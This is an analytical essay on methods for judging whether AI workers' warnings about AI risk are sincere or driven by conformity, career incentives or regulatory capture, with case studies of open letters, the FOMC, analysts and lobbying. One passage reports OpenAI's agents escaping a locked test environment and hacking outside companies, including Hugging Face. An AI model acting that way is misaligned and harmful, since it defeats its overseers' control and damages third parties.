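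Another experiment, which Fiorin describes in his dissertation, suggests how to check whether a gap comes from conformity. Researchers offered people a bonus if they authorised a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. People accepted less often when they expected the surveyor to see their choice. This difference disappeared when they thought Donald Trump was popular, whether they got that impression from the researchers or from his election victory.

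An equivalent test for AI staff would tell a random half of respondents what their colleagues had said in an earlier anonymous survey. The conformist who believes 3 says 6 because she thinks the norm is 8. If she learns that her colleagues' real average is 5, her public answer should fall to 3 + 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 4.2, while her anonymous answer stays at 3. If her anonymous answer also changed, she would be treating her colleagues' opinions as evidence, not merely conforming.

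### Hiding one answer in a count

Some employees won't trust any promise of anonymity. A list experiment lets them answer without telling anyone, including the researcher, what they think of the sensitive statement:

1. The researcher writes four harmless statements, such as "I would like to work from home more often".
2. A random half of the respondents see these four and report how many they agree with, without saying which.
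3. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive statement, and also report only a number.
4. The researcher subtracts the first group's average from the second's.

Suppose the averages are 1.90 and 2.35. Because the lists were assigned at random, both groups should agree with about the same number of harmless statements. The extra 0.45 comes from the fifth statement, so an estimated 45% of respondents agree with it.

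However, the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If each one splits people evenly and the answers are unrelated, the variance of the count is 4 × 0.25 = 1 in the first group and up to 1.25 in the second. With 1,000 respondents, 500 in each group, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1.25/500) = 0.13, or 13 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 32% to 58%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of 3 points.

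If 55% of employees agreed with the statement in public, this experiment could not show that any of them were conforming. It would need about 3,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, even if the public figure were exact. Only 2,778 people answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

Pairing opposing harmless statements reduces the number of respondents needed. For example, most people will agree that they prefer working at home or that they prefer the office, but few will agree with both. If such pairs cut the variance of the harmless count to a quarter, about 1,200 respondents would be enough. But reducing the variance also reduces the protection for respondents. If nearly everyone agrees with exactly two harmless statements, a respondent who answers "three" has more or less admitted to agreeing with the sensitive one.

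Researchers can rarely check whether these methods work, because they seldom know the true answers. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016), Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro compared survey estimates with the official result of Mississippi's 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion amendment. When asked directly, too few voters admitted to having voted against the amendment. A list experiment came much closer to the official result, but two other indirect methods had even less bias.

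One of those methods, randomised response, may suit AI researchers better. In a typical version, each respondent rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a 1, says "no" on a 6, and otherwise answers truthfully. If 45% really agree, about 47% will say "yes" (1/6 + 2/3 × 0.45), and the pollster can calculate the true figure from that result. With 1,000 people the margin of error is about 5 points, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 450 people. However, someone who rolls a 1 has to say "yes" to a claim she may reject, and anyone who distrusts the survey might refuse.

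A vote is also easier to report than a belief, because voters in Mississippi knew how they had voted, but an engineer may have no settled opinion about extinction to hide. All these methods describe only groups, so they can't show whether any particular person who warned about AI was conforming.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Open letters, unlike anonymous surveys, exist to show people who else has signed. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), 1,273 two days later (Le360, *More than 1,200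 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). The total later reached 1,386.

By those figures, about 82% of the eventual signers were on the list the day it came out, so most signers can't have added their names because they saw a famous one on the public list. However, colleagues could have told them privately who was going to sign.

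*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list posted online by akrolsmir (2026), includes 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These numbers don't show where the pressure to sign was strongest, because Google has far more employees than Anthropic. Signing was clearly acceptable to some powerful people, since Dario Amodei and Jack Clark signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes. An OpenAI employee could therefore have signed from conviction, to fit in with her team, or to please her employer.

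The 267 people who signed anonymously are harder to explain by conformity. They got no public credit, and their colleagues couldn't tell from the list that they had signed. They may have told people privately, but someone seeking approval probably wouldn't leave their name off. Some may have signed to increase the total and so influence Washington, which would be a policy motive compatible with sincere concern.

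Anonymous signers may also have expected disapproval. Roughly a third of Google's signers withheld their names, compared with just under a quarter of Anthropic's and about a sixth of OpenAI's. Perhaps public support for a slowdown was less welcome at Google. Google's staff may also have had stricter rules about speaking publicly, or valued their privacy more.

Seventy signers added comments, and several expressed reservations. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he feared regulatory capture. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing AI could do more harm than good if governments handled it badly. These comments suggest that people could sign without pretending to agree with everything. But only 6% of signers commented, and those with unusual views were probably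 more likely to want to explain themselves.

Other comments gave coordination as a reason to care about colleagues' signatures, which has little to do with approval. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that companies and countries could coordinate once they all saw that the others wanted to slow down too. An earlier letter by Google and OpenAI staff, about military uses of AI, made a similar point about government pressure on the companies: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

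An engineer may have believed for years that the labs should be able to slow down, but kept quiet because she thought she was alone. If she signs after 50 colleagues do, she has followed the group, but her signature reflects her belief better than her silence did. Kuran's theory allows for this as well. A run of signatures can mean that people are copying each other, or that they have stopped hiding what they think.

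### Why signing together proves little

Suppose 60% of a lab's safety team signs such a letter, while only 20% of a product team does. This looks like peer influence, but members of a team tend to act alike for at least three reasons:

- They were similar to begin with. People who worry about AI apply to join safety teams.
- They have the same information. The whole team may have seen the same alarming test result.
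- They influence each other. One person signs, and that makes a colleague more likely to sign.

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1993 how hard it is to tell these apart, and called this difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and their reflection move together, but doesn't know how mirrors work, can't tell which causes the other to move.

The signing rate doesn't help test for conformity, because different combinations of independent willingness to sign and influence from colleagues can produce the same rate. Let a be the share of a team that would sign if colleagues had no influence, and let β be the number of percentage points by which each additional percentage point of signers raises everyone else's signing rate. The share that ends up signing, r, must then satisfy r = a + βr, so r = a / (1 − β).

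| Account of the safety team | Would sign anyway (a) | Influence (β) | Share that signs (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Moderate influence | 30% | 0.5 | 60% |
| Strong influence | 15% | 0.75 | 60% |

If the middle row is right, half the people who signed did so only because others had. Adding the product team doesn't show which account is right, because each can also produce the 20% there if a is smaller. We also can't tell from the value of a alone whether the members were worried when they joined or became worried after seeing the same test result.

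"Pacing the Frontier" came out a week after news that complicates such comparisons. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Sam Altman said the breach had affected him viscerally, and Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it an "undeniable warning sign" in his comment on the letter. Hundreds of people could have signed that week because the same news frightened them, without paying attention to each other.

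### Data that would separate influence from similarity

The copied list gives no signing times. It starts with chief scientists and puts most of the anonymous signers at the end, so it is clearly not in the order in which people signed. Many entries name only a company. The job titles in the others range from alignment researchers to recruiters and sales staff, which shows that support extended beyond the safety teams but not which signers sit next to each other.

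Signing times would help a little. Someone who signed before any of her colleagues can't have been copying them, although she may have known that they planned to sign. Bursts of signatures within teams would be consistent with colleagues influencing one another, but also with a manager forwarding the letter to everyone at once.

A researcher who also knew each person's team could compare people who do the same job at the same company but have different colleagues. This reduces the problem of shared news, since all of them heard about Hugging Face. People choosing their own teams would still be a problem, unless the company assigned them for unrelated reasons.

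The best evidence would come from inviting people in a random order. Suppose the organisers of the next letter pick 100 teams and, in a random half of them, invite one member a week before the rest. Of these early invitees, 60% sign, and their teammates can see it. When the other members get their invitations, 36% sign in the teams with an early invitee and 30% in the teams without one. Chance decided which teams had an early invitee, so neither similarity nor shared news should explain the 6-point difference. Only 60% of the early invitees signed, so the effect of seeing a teammate's signature is about 6 / 0.6 = 10 percentage points. (This assumes that an early invitee who didn't sign had no effect on the others. If she spent the week arguing against the letter, the estimate would be wrong.)

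The 10 points would still combine conformity with other kinds of influence, because a teammate who signs early may also persuade people or reassure them that they won't be alone. The organisers could learn more by randomly telling half of the later invitees that the letter will print their names and the other half that it won't. If an early signature increased signing only among people whose names would appear, those people were probably seeking approval or safety in numbers. If it increased anonymous signing just as much, the early signer had more likely changed what her colleagues believed.

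## Testing for career concerns by following people through job changes

An engineer who signs an open letter a week after her teammate may want the teammate's approval. She may also want a promotion or a job at another company. A job change can help separate these motives because it changes who decides her pay and prospects, while she can keep the same friends. If she sounds much more or much less worried under a new employer, career concerns may have shaped what she said in at least one of the jobs. But people often change jobs because they have changed their minds, which could also explain the difference.

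### Standing out and fitting in

The standard theory of career concerns comes from the economist Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). Employers in his model can't see how able a worker is, so they estimate it from her performance and pay her what they expect her to produce. She puts in extra effort that they can't see, hoping they will mistake it for ability. They know that everyone does this and correct for it, so she fools nobody. But she can't stop, because they would correct her results anyway and conclude that she was less able than she is. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, fixed some errors in the mathematics without changing the main results.)

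The incentive is strongest early in a career. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, give the formula for what a little extra effort in year t is worth, added up over all future years s = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

reward = Σ βˢ × h / (hₜ + s × h)

Here h is how informative one year's performance is, hₜ is how firm the employers' opinion of her already is, and β is the value of a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. If their first impression is as informative as one year's performance and β is 0.9, the reward is about 1.56 in her first year and 0.32 in her twentieth. It falls because by then they have seen so much of her work that another year hardly changes their opinion.

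Career concerns can also make people copy each other. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, explains that smart people see "a piece of the same truth", while the others see noise. So two managers who agree both look smarter, and they share the blame if the investment fails.

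For example, imagine that half of all safety researchers are able. Two able researchers who study the same AI system always agree on whether it is dangerous, and anyone else's conclusion is a coin toss. An employer who thinks both are speaking honestly should raise her estimate that the second one is able from 50% to 60% if they agree, and lower it to 33% if they don't. She can do this without knowing who is right. That makes the model a worrying fit for warnings about extinction, where nobody can yet check the answer and agreement may be much of what an employer has to go on. (Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able people to see related evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that it happens in the model even without this, except in degenerate cases.)

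This kind of herding looks just like conformity from the outside. But a conformist wants her colleagues' approval, so she should keep agreeing with them however senior she becomes, while someone protecting her reputation with employers should feel freer to disagree once that reputation is secure.

Some people protect their careers by disagreeing. Hansen and colleagues review theories in which people unsure of their ability stay close to the expected view, while people who know their ability exaggerate their differences to look confident. So we can't tell from theory alone whether a career motive makes an AI researcher sound more or less alarmed. We would first have to find out what her employers reward.

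### The committee that learned it was on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, provides an unusually good test. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, as a congressman put pressure on the committee, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The central bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings. Chairman Alan Greenspan had told Congress he feared publicity would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

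Members hadn't chosen this change, and most hadn't seen it coming. But the economy changed in those years too, and members would have talked differently about a recession and a recovery even if their discussions had stayed secret. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members who had spent different lengths of time at the central bank, because they all faced the same economy but newcomers had more reason to prove themselves.

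They studied the 19 members serving in October 1993, using transcripts from four years before and four years after. They counted the numbers, statements and questions each member used, and had software sort the words into 40 topics. From the topics, they estimated how likely each member was to go along with Greenspan's proposal. The table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before October 1993.

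| Part of the meeting | Measure | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | Numbers mentioned | +48% |
| Interest-rate policy | Numbers mentioned | +78% |
| Interest-rate policy | Statements made | −34% |
| Interest-rate policy | Questions asked | −52% |
| Interest-rate policy | Estimated chance of not dissenting | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly. When they discussed the economy, which members could prepare for, they used more figures and covered a wider range of topics. After the committee turned to policy and Greenspan had stated his view, newcomers asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and became slightly less likely to disagree.

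The evidence on dissent is the weakest. When the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40, the effect was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. It also wasn't significant on an older measure, for which someone read the transcripts and looked for dissent. The fall in questions is more convincing, although a newcomer who asks fewer questions may just be better prepared.

The researchers also ran a placebo test, pretending the change had happened in October 1990. A real effect of the transcripts should not appear three years early. Nearly all the placebo results were insignificant, but the estimate for numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5%, almost the same as the real one. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to noise. They may be right, but it is a reason to trust the large estimate in the first row of the table less.

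A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed the effect on dissent. Averaged over all 19 members, the estimated chance of not dissenting fell by 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from no change. A study of an AI lab could miss an effect in the same way if a new rule about public statements silenced junior staff but did not affect senior staff.

After 1993, what newcomers talked about became a better guide to what Greenspan and the others would discuss at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues concluded that newcomers' extra preparation probably outweighed their extra caution. An AI researcher who knows that future employers will read her warning may likewise check her evidence more carefully, so finding a career motive doesn't by itself show that it made her less accurate.

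### Analysts and forecasters

People have a career motive for what they say only if an employer rewards or punishes them for it. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) examined both job losses and forecasting behavior among stock analysts, who predict companies' profits. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold ones, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In line with this risk, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

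Employers may also prefer errors in one direction. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job. When an analyst's own firm was helping a company sell its shares, accuracy mattered less to the analyst's career and optimism mattered more. This would be a reason to check whom an AI lab promotes before guessing at its employees' motives. If a lab promotes staff who reassure customers, a career-minded employee there would probably play down the danger.

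Economic forecasters seem to grow bolder with age. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) used an annual Business Week survey that covered 118 economists and 15 computer models from 1971 to 1992, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. For every ten years of experience, forecasts of economic growth were 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus, which is a lot when growth is often only 2% or 3%. The bolder forecasts were also less accurate on the whole, which suggests that the older forecasters weren't disagreeing because they knew better. Lamont attributes the pattern to reputation, though some older forecasters may have been relying on outdated methods.

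This result depends on the survey. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) tested it on a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got contradictory results, which its author thought a difference in method could explain. Anonymity is a plausible explanation, because the Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast, so nobody can build a reputation by giving a daring answer.

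Age and experience also bring other changes, such as more wealth and knowledge. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* avoids some of this problem by comparing stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. The winners' reputations improve suddenly, while both groups age at the same rate. A similar study in AI could compare researchers who won a major prize with those who narrowly missed it, if the judges were willing to name the runners-up.

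An important difference between all these professions and AI safety is how soon predictions can be checked. Everyone knows within a year or so whether a growth forecast was right, but an AI researcher could warn about extinction for her whole career without anyone being able to judge whether she was right.

### Comparing leavers with colleagues who stayed

To apply this method to AI, a researcher would list everyone who left certain labs in a given year, including those who said nothing when they left. For each leaver, she would find a colleague who stayed and had a similar job, seniority and record of public statements. She would then rate what both told similar audiences in the year before the departure and the year after it. The numbers in this table are invented and use the same 10-point scale as before.

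| Group | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the lab | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Stayed | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The colleagues who stayed became 1 point more alarmed, perhaps because of the year's news. The leavers would presumably have become 1 point more alarmed too if they had stayed. The other 2 points of their increase are the difference-in-differences estimate of the change specific to the leavers.

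If career concerns caused those 2 points, junior people who leave should account for more of the change than senior ones. The researcher should also separate people by where they go, since a rival lab, a university and a safety charity may each reward different statements. People who retire are especially useful to study because they no longer have an employer to please.

### Hinton leaves Google

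Geoffrey Hinton nearly retired when he left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". According to Alexander, he has since put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%.

If Hinton's account is accurate, he was holding back at Google, so his public statements there understated his concern. But he had little reason to fear for his career. He already had a Turing Award, and under Holmström's theory, someone so well known should care least about impressing employers. His own explanation sounds more like loyalty to Google, or concern for its business. Leaving removed all of these restraints at once, so we can't tell from his departure which one mattered.

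Hinton's beliefs had also changed shortly before he left. He said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. People who stayed at Google were also speaking up, including Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind and signed the extinction statement four weeks after Hinton's announcement. So some of the change in what Hinton said publicly would probably have happened even if he had stayed.

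### OpenAI drops its exit terms

In May 2024 OpenAI made it less risky for people who had already left to criticize the company. It had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had earned. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released former employees from the promise. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

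The end of the terms is a better natural experiment than a resignation because it changed the risk of criticising OpenAI for people who had left long before and didn't change jobs that month. A researcher could compare them with former Google DeepMind staff. If the share who publicly criticised their old employer rose from 5% to 15% in the OpenAI group and from 5% to 8% in the DeepMind group, the end of the terms would account for about 7 percentage points of the rise in the OpenAI group.

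One complication is that OpenAI's non-disparagement terms reportedly forbade people to mention that the terms existed, so it would be hard to find out who had signed them. Another is that news of the terms may have made some former employees angry enough to speak. And a promise not to disparage OpenAI doesn't stop anyone from saying that AI in general could be catastrophic, so the researcher would have to count criticism of the company separately from warnings about the technology.

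About two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against those who speak out. Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had never accepted the terms, so the letter may not have been a result of OpenAI's decision.

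Whether signers gave their names is more informative. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave theirs. If employment had nothing to do with it, a split this lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 22 times. This fits the idea that people stay quiet to protect their jobs. However, the comparison covers only 11 people, and a current Google DeepMind employee signed by name.

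### Why people leave

Most departures are much harder to interpret than the end of OpenAI's terms. At least three explanations fit the invented leavers who went from 4 to 7:

| What happened | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| The old employer discouraged warnings | Believes 6, subtracts 2 | Believes 7, subtracts nothing |
| The new employer rewards warnings | Believes 4, adds nothing | Believes 5, adds 2 |
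| She changed her mind and left because of it | Believes 4, adds nothing | Believes 7, adds nothing |

In the last row, the difference-in-differences estimate is still 2, even though career concerns play no part. This is probably the most common way for the test to go wrong, because fear of AI is a good reason to leave an AI company.

Earlier statements can help show whether someone was already becoming more alarmed before she left. If her ratings were 2, 3 and 4 in the three years before she left and 5 in the year after, while her colleagues stayed at 4 throughout, then she was already becoming more alarmed by a point a year. Someone who compared only the last two years would wrongly conclude that leaving added 1 point. This check works like the placebo test on the FOMC, but only if she was free to say what she thought. If her employer discouraged warnings, she could have grown more alarmed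 for years without saying so publicly, though internal messages or a resignation letter might reveal it.

Many prominent people who leave AI companies also go into work that depends on others taking the danger seriously. Alexander names Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on AI alignment and later spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI and puts the chance that it kills everyone at about 80%. Donors are unlikely to support such organisations if they think the risk is negligible. But people who really believed those estimates would probably choose the same work, so we can learn little about their motives from their choice of job.

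Jacob Coxon doesn't fit the herding theory well. After four months at Anthropic, he should have had good reason to avoid attention, and he gave up a chance at a lot of money. He may have been too worried to care about his career, or he may have seen better prospects elsewhere.

The best evidence would come from job changes that employees did not choose, such as when a lab closes an office or a large AI company buys a start-up. If those employees' public statements about AI began to match their new employer's within weeks, a sincere change of mind would be a less likely explanation, although the new employer might also have shown them frightening test results. There may be too few such cases to study each lab separately.

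### What Amodei said before he had a company

Another way to reduce these problems is to look at what someone said before entering the industry, as Alexander does with Dario Amodei.

On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a debate about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The debate, which has a 62-page record, also included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about those dangers. According to Alexander, Amodei didn't work in technology at all at the time but was already discussing the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity.

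He had no AI company to promote or AI employer to please. He might have wanted to impress the people in the room, or to work in AI one day, but a fear of superintelligence was unlikely to help him get hired by an AI lab in 2013. The debate is therefore strong evidence that his concern didn't begin as a way to sell shares in Anthropic, which didn't exist yet, or to win favourable rules for it.

The second record is a July 2017 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. By then Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI, on a team of two with Christiano, and a third person was about to join. He worried that companies would race to build AI and neglect safety, and he hoped they could be brought to cooperate.

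This interview is weaker evidence about motive, because someone who is building a safety team benefits if others think safety is important. It is more useful as evidence of consistency, because he was already describing the same problem and a similar solution nine years before he asked the labs to slow down together. Alexander also cites a New Yorker report on Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired as a policy adviser that year. Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives that the labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. He proposed this inside the company, so it can't have been merely a performance for the public.

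None of this explains why Amodei's emphasis has changed. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 14,000 words on how well things could go with AI. Lovely describes it as partly a conscious response to Amodei's reputation as a "doomer". Less than two years later, Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. A belief he has held since 2013 can't by itself explain both the essay and the call for restraint.

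Altman's emphasis changed too. In June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, he said publicly that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, didn't mention extinction and named only one specific harm, disruption to jobs. Lovely thinks the founders' statements from a decade ago were fairly close to what they believed then, but allows that they may have changed their minds since.

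Alexander's examples are also people who warn about AI today. A fairer test would be to take everyone who now runs a large AI developer, including those who were never worried, and look up what they said before they had a stake in it. Even then, early warnings would be common among lab leaders if they founded labs partly out of fear of AI.

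## Testing for industry capture by asking who gains

Asking who gains is the most popular test of motive in the public argument about AI, but it is easy to misuse, because sincere people often support rules that happen to make somebody rich. Amodei, for example, worried about superintelligence in 2013, long before he co-founded Anthropic, which may now profit from the rules that his worry supports.

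### Stigler's theory of regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the classic version of this suspicion in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products (butter makers would like to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Limits on new competitors are usually worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. He cited the board that regulated American airlines, which had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

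Stigler tested the idea on the limits that every American state had placed on truck size and weight by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking freight from the railroads and competed best over short distances, so railroads had the most to fear where their freight journeys were short. Stigler compared 48 states and found that where the average rail journey was 100 miles longer, the weight limit for four-wheeled trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher. Limits were also looser where farmers had more trucks and where the roads were better. These three factors explained half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

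In his most telling example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road in both cases. The details of a rule can therefore reveal who wanted it, even when its stated purpose is respectable.

A mostly admiring ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's theory. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now treat it as the source of the idea. Stigler didn't think politics always favours the biggest firms. When the government rationed imported oil in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries a quota worth 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%.

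The economist Sam Peltzman later proposed a milder version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples of rules that may improve health or safety and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove a new drug is safe than small ones can, and many smaller banks disappeared after the American banking reforms of 2010. An AI safety rule could likewise both prevent accidents and protect the largest labs from competition.

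### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a government job reviewing costly regulations. He expected companies to welcome his help, but some were afraid he would get rid of the rules. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close.

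Compulsory testing of AI models could attract a similar coalition. Suppose testing costs every developer $10 million a year. A lab with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on testing, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%. The lab would gain an advantage over the start-up whether its executives feared AI or dismissed the danger. The hypothetical head of safety could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger if she fears AI and owns shares in the lab.

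Knowing that bootleggers profit from Sunday closing therefore doesn't tell us why any particular person supports it. Asking the same person about a crackdown on illegal alcohol would help, because a Baptist would support it and a bootlegger would not.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Most accusations of capture in AI assume that large labs want strict rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), found that policy experts mostly feared the opposite. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mainly in the United States. They asked what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies try to influence it. The experts named these channels most often:

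| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing university research, often through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing only the flattering parts |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Using the prestige of executives and engineers |
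| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, shared events and ties to journalists |

A majority worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet made money from their products, so they had little to protect. That reason is out of date now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares. The other said that when training a model costs a billion dollars, the expense keeps small firms out without a law, which is still a reasonable point.

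Several of the channels involve reassuring people about AI. One expert described executives who promote "builders" and claim that anyone who really understands AI isn't afraid of it. Others said companies warn officials that regulation itself is dangerous because it would help China win an AI race.

The numbers show how many interviews mentioned each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American policy. Wei and colleagues also caution that some accusations of capture serve the interests of the companies that make them.

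### Reading the request

A warning usually comes with a request, and the details of that request can serve the same purpose as the question about illegal alcohol. An observer should ask whether the proposed rule would bind the speaker's own firm, exempt it, or fall mainly on smaller rivals. If the head of safety wants outside testing only for models that her lab and two others can afford to build, her firm will pay. If she wants it for everyone who publishes a model, small developers will suffer most. If she proposes to excuse any firm with its own testing department, and only the large labs have one, her firm will be exempt.

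OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act shows why the details matter. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described what the company had requested in Europe, using documents obtained through freedom of information requests. The draft Act imposed strict duties, such as human oversight, on systems it classed as "high risk". In a seven-page paper of September 2022, OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk but could be used in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or pictures could pass for human work, and it wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

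The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and gave developers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI's lobbying may not fully explain the outcome, since Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that use AI for risky purposes instead of those that build general-purpose models.

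This is poor evidence that OpenAI wanted strict rules in order to crush its rivals, because it asked for looser ones that would save it money. It is better evidence for industry capture in the wider sense, if the company presented itself as eager for regulation while resisting the law that was closest to passing. But the comparison is far from perfect, because the paper came eight months before Altman's testimony and ChatGPT was released in between. Someone could also sincerely want licences for future systems and light rules for GPT-3. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views. Some of its requests also had a safety rationale, such as permission to fix a model quickly without waiting for a long official assessment.

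Altman made a remark in the month of the testimony that is a closer match. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU AI Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

### Four companies, several rules

A single law could happen to suit a company, so comparing several is better. Besides the EU's AI Act, two Californian bills are useful because one required much more of developers than the other.

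SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

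The table also includes the EU's 2025 code of practice, which is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders say about catastrophe | Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement | Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 25% | Zuckerberg dismissed fear of an AI takeover | Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement |
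| EU AI Act | Lobbied to loosen it in 2022, signed the code in 2025 | Signed the code | Refused to sign the code | Lobbied to loosen it, signed the code |
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Endorsed | Called it a positive step | Did not endorse |
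| White House accord | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

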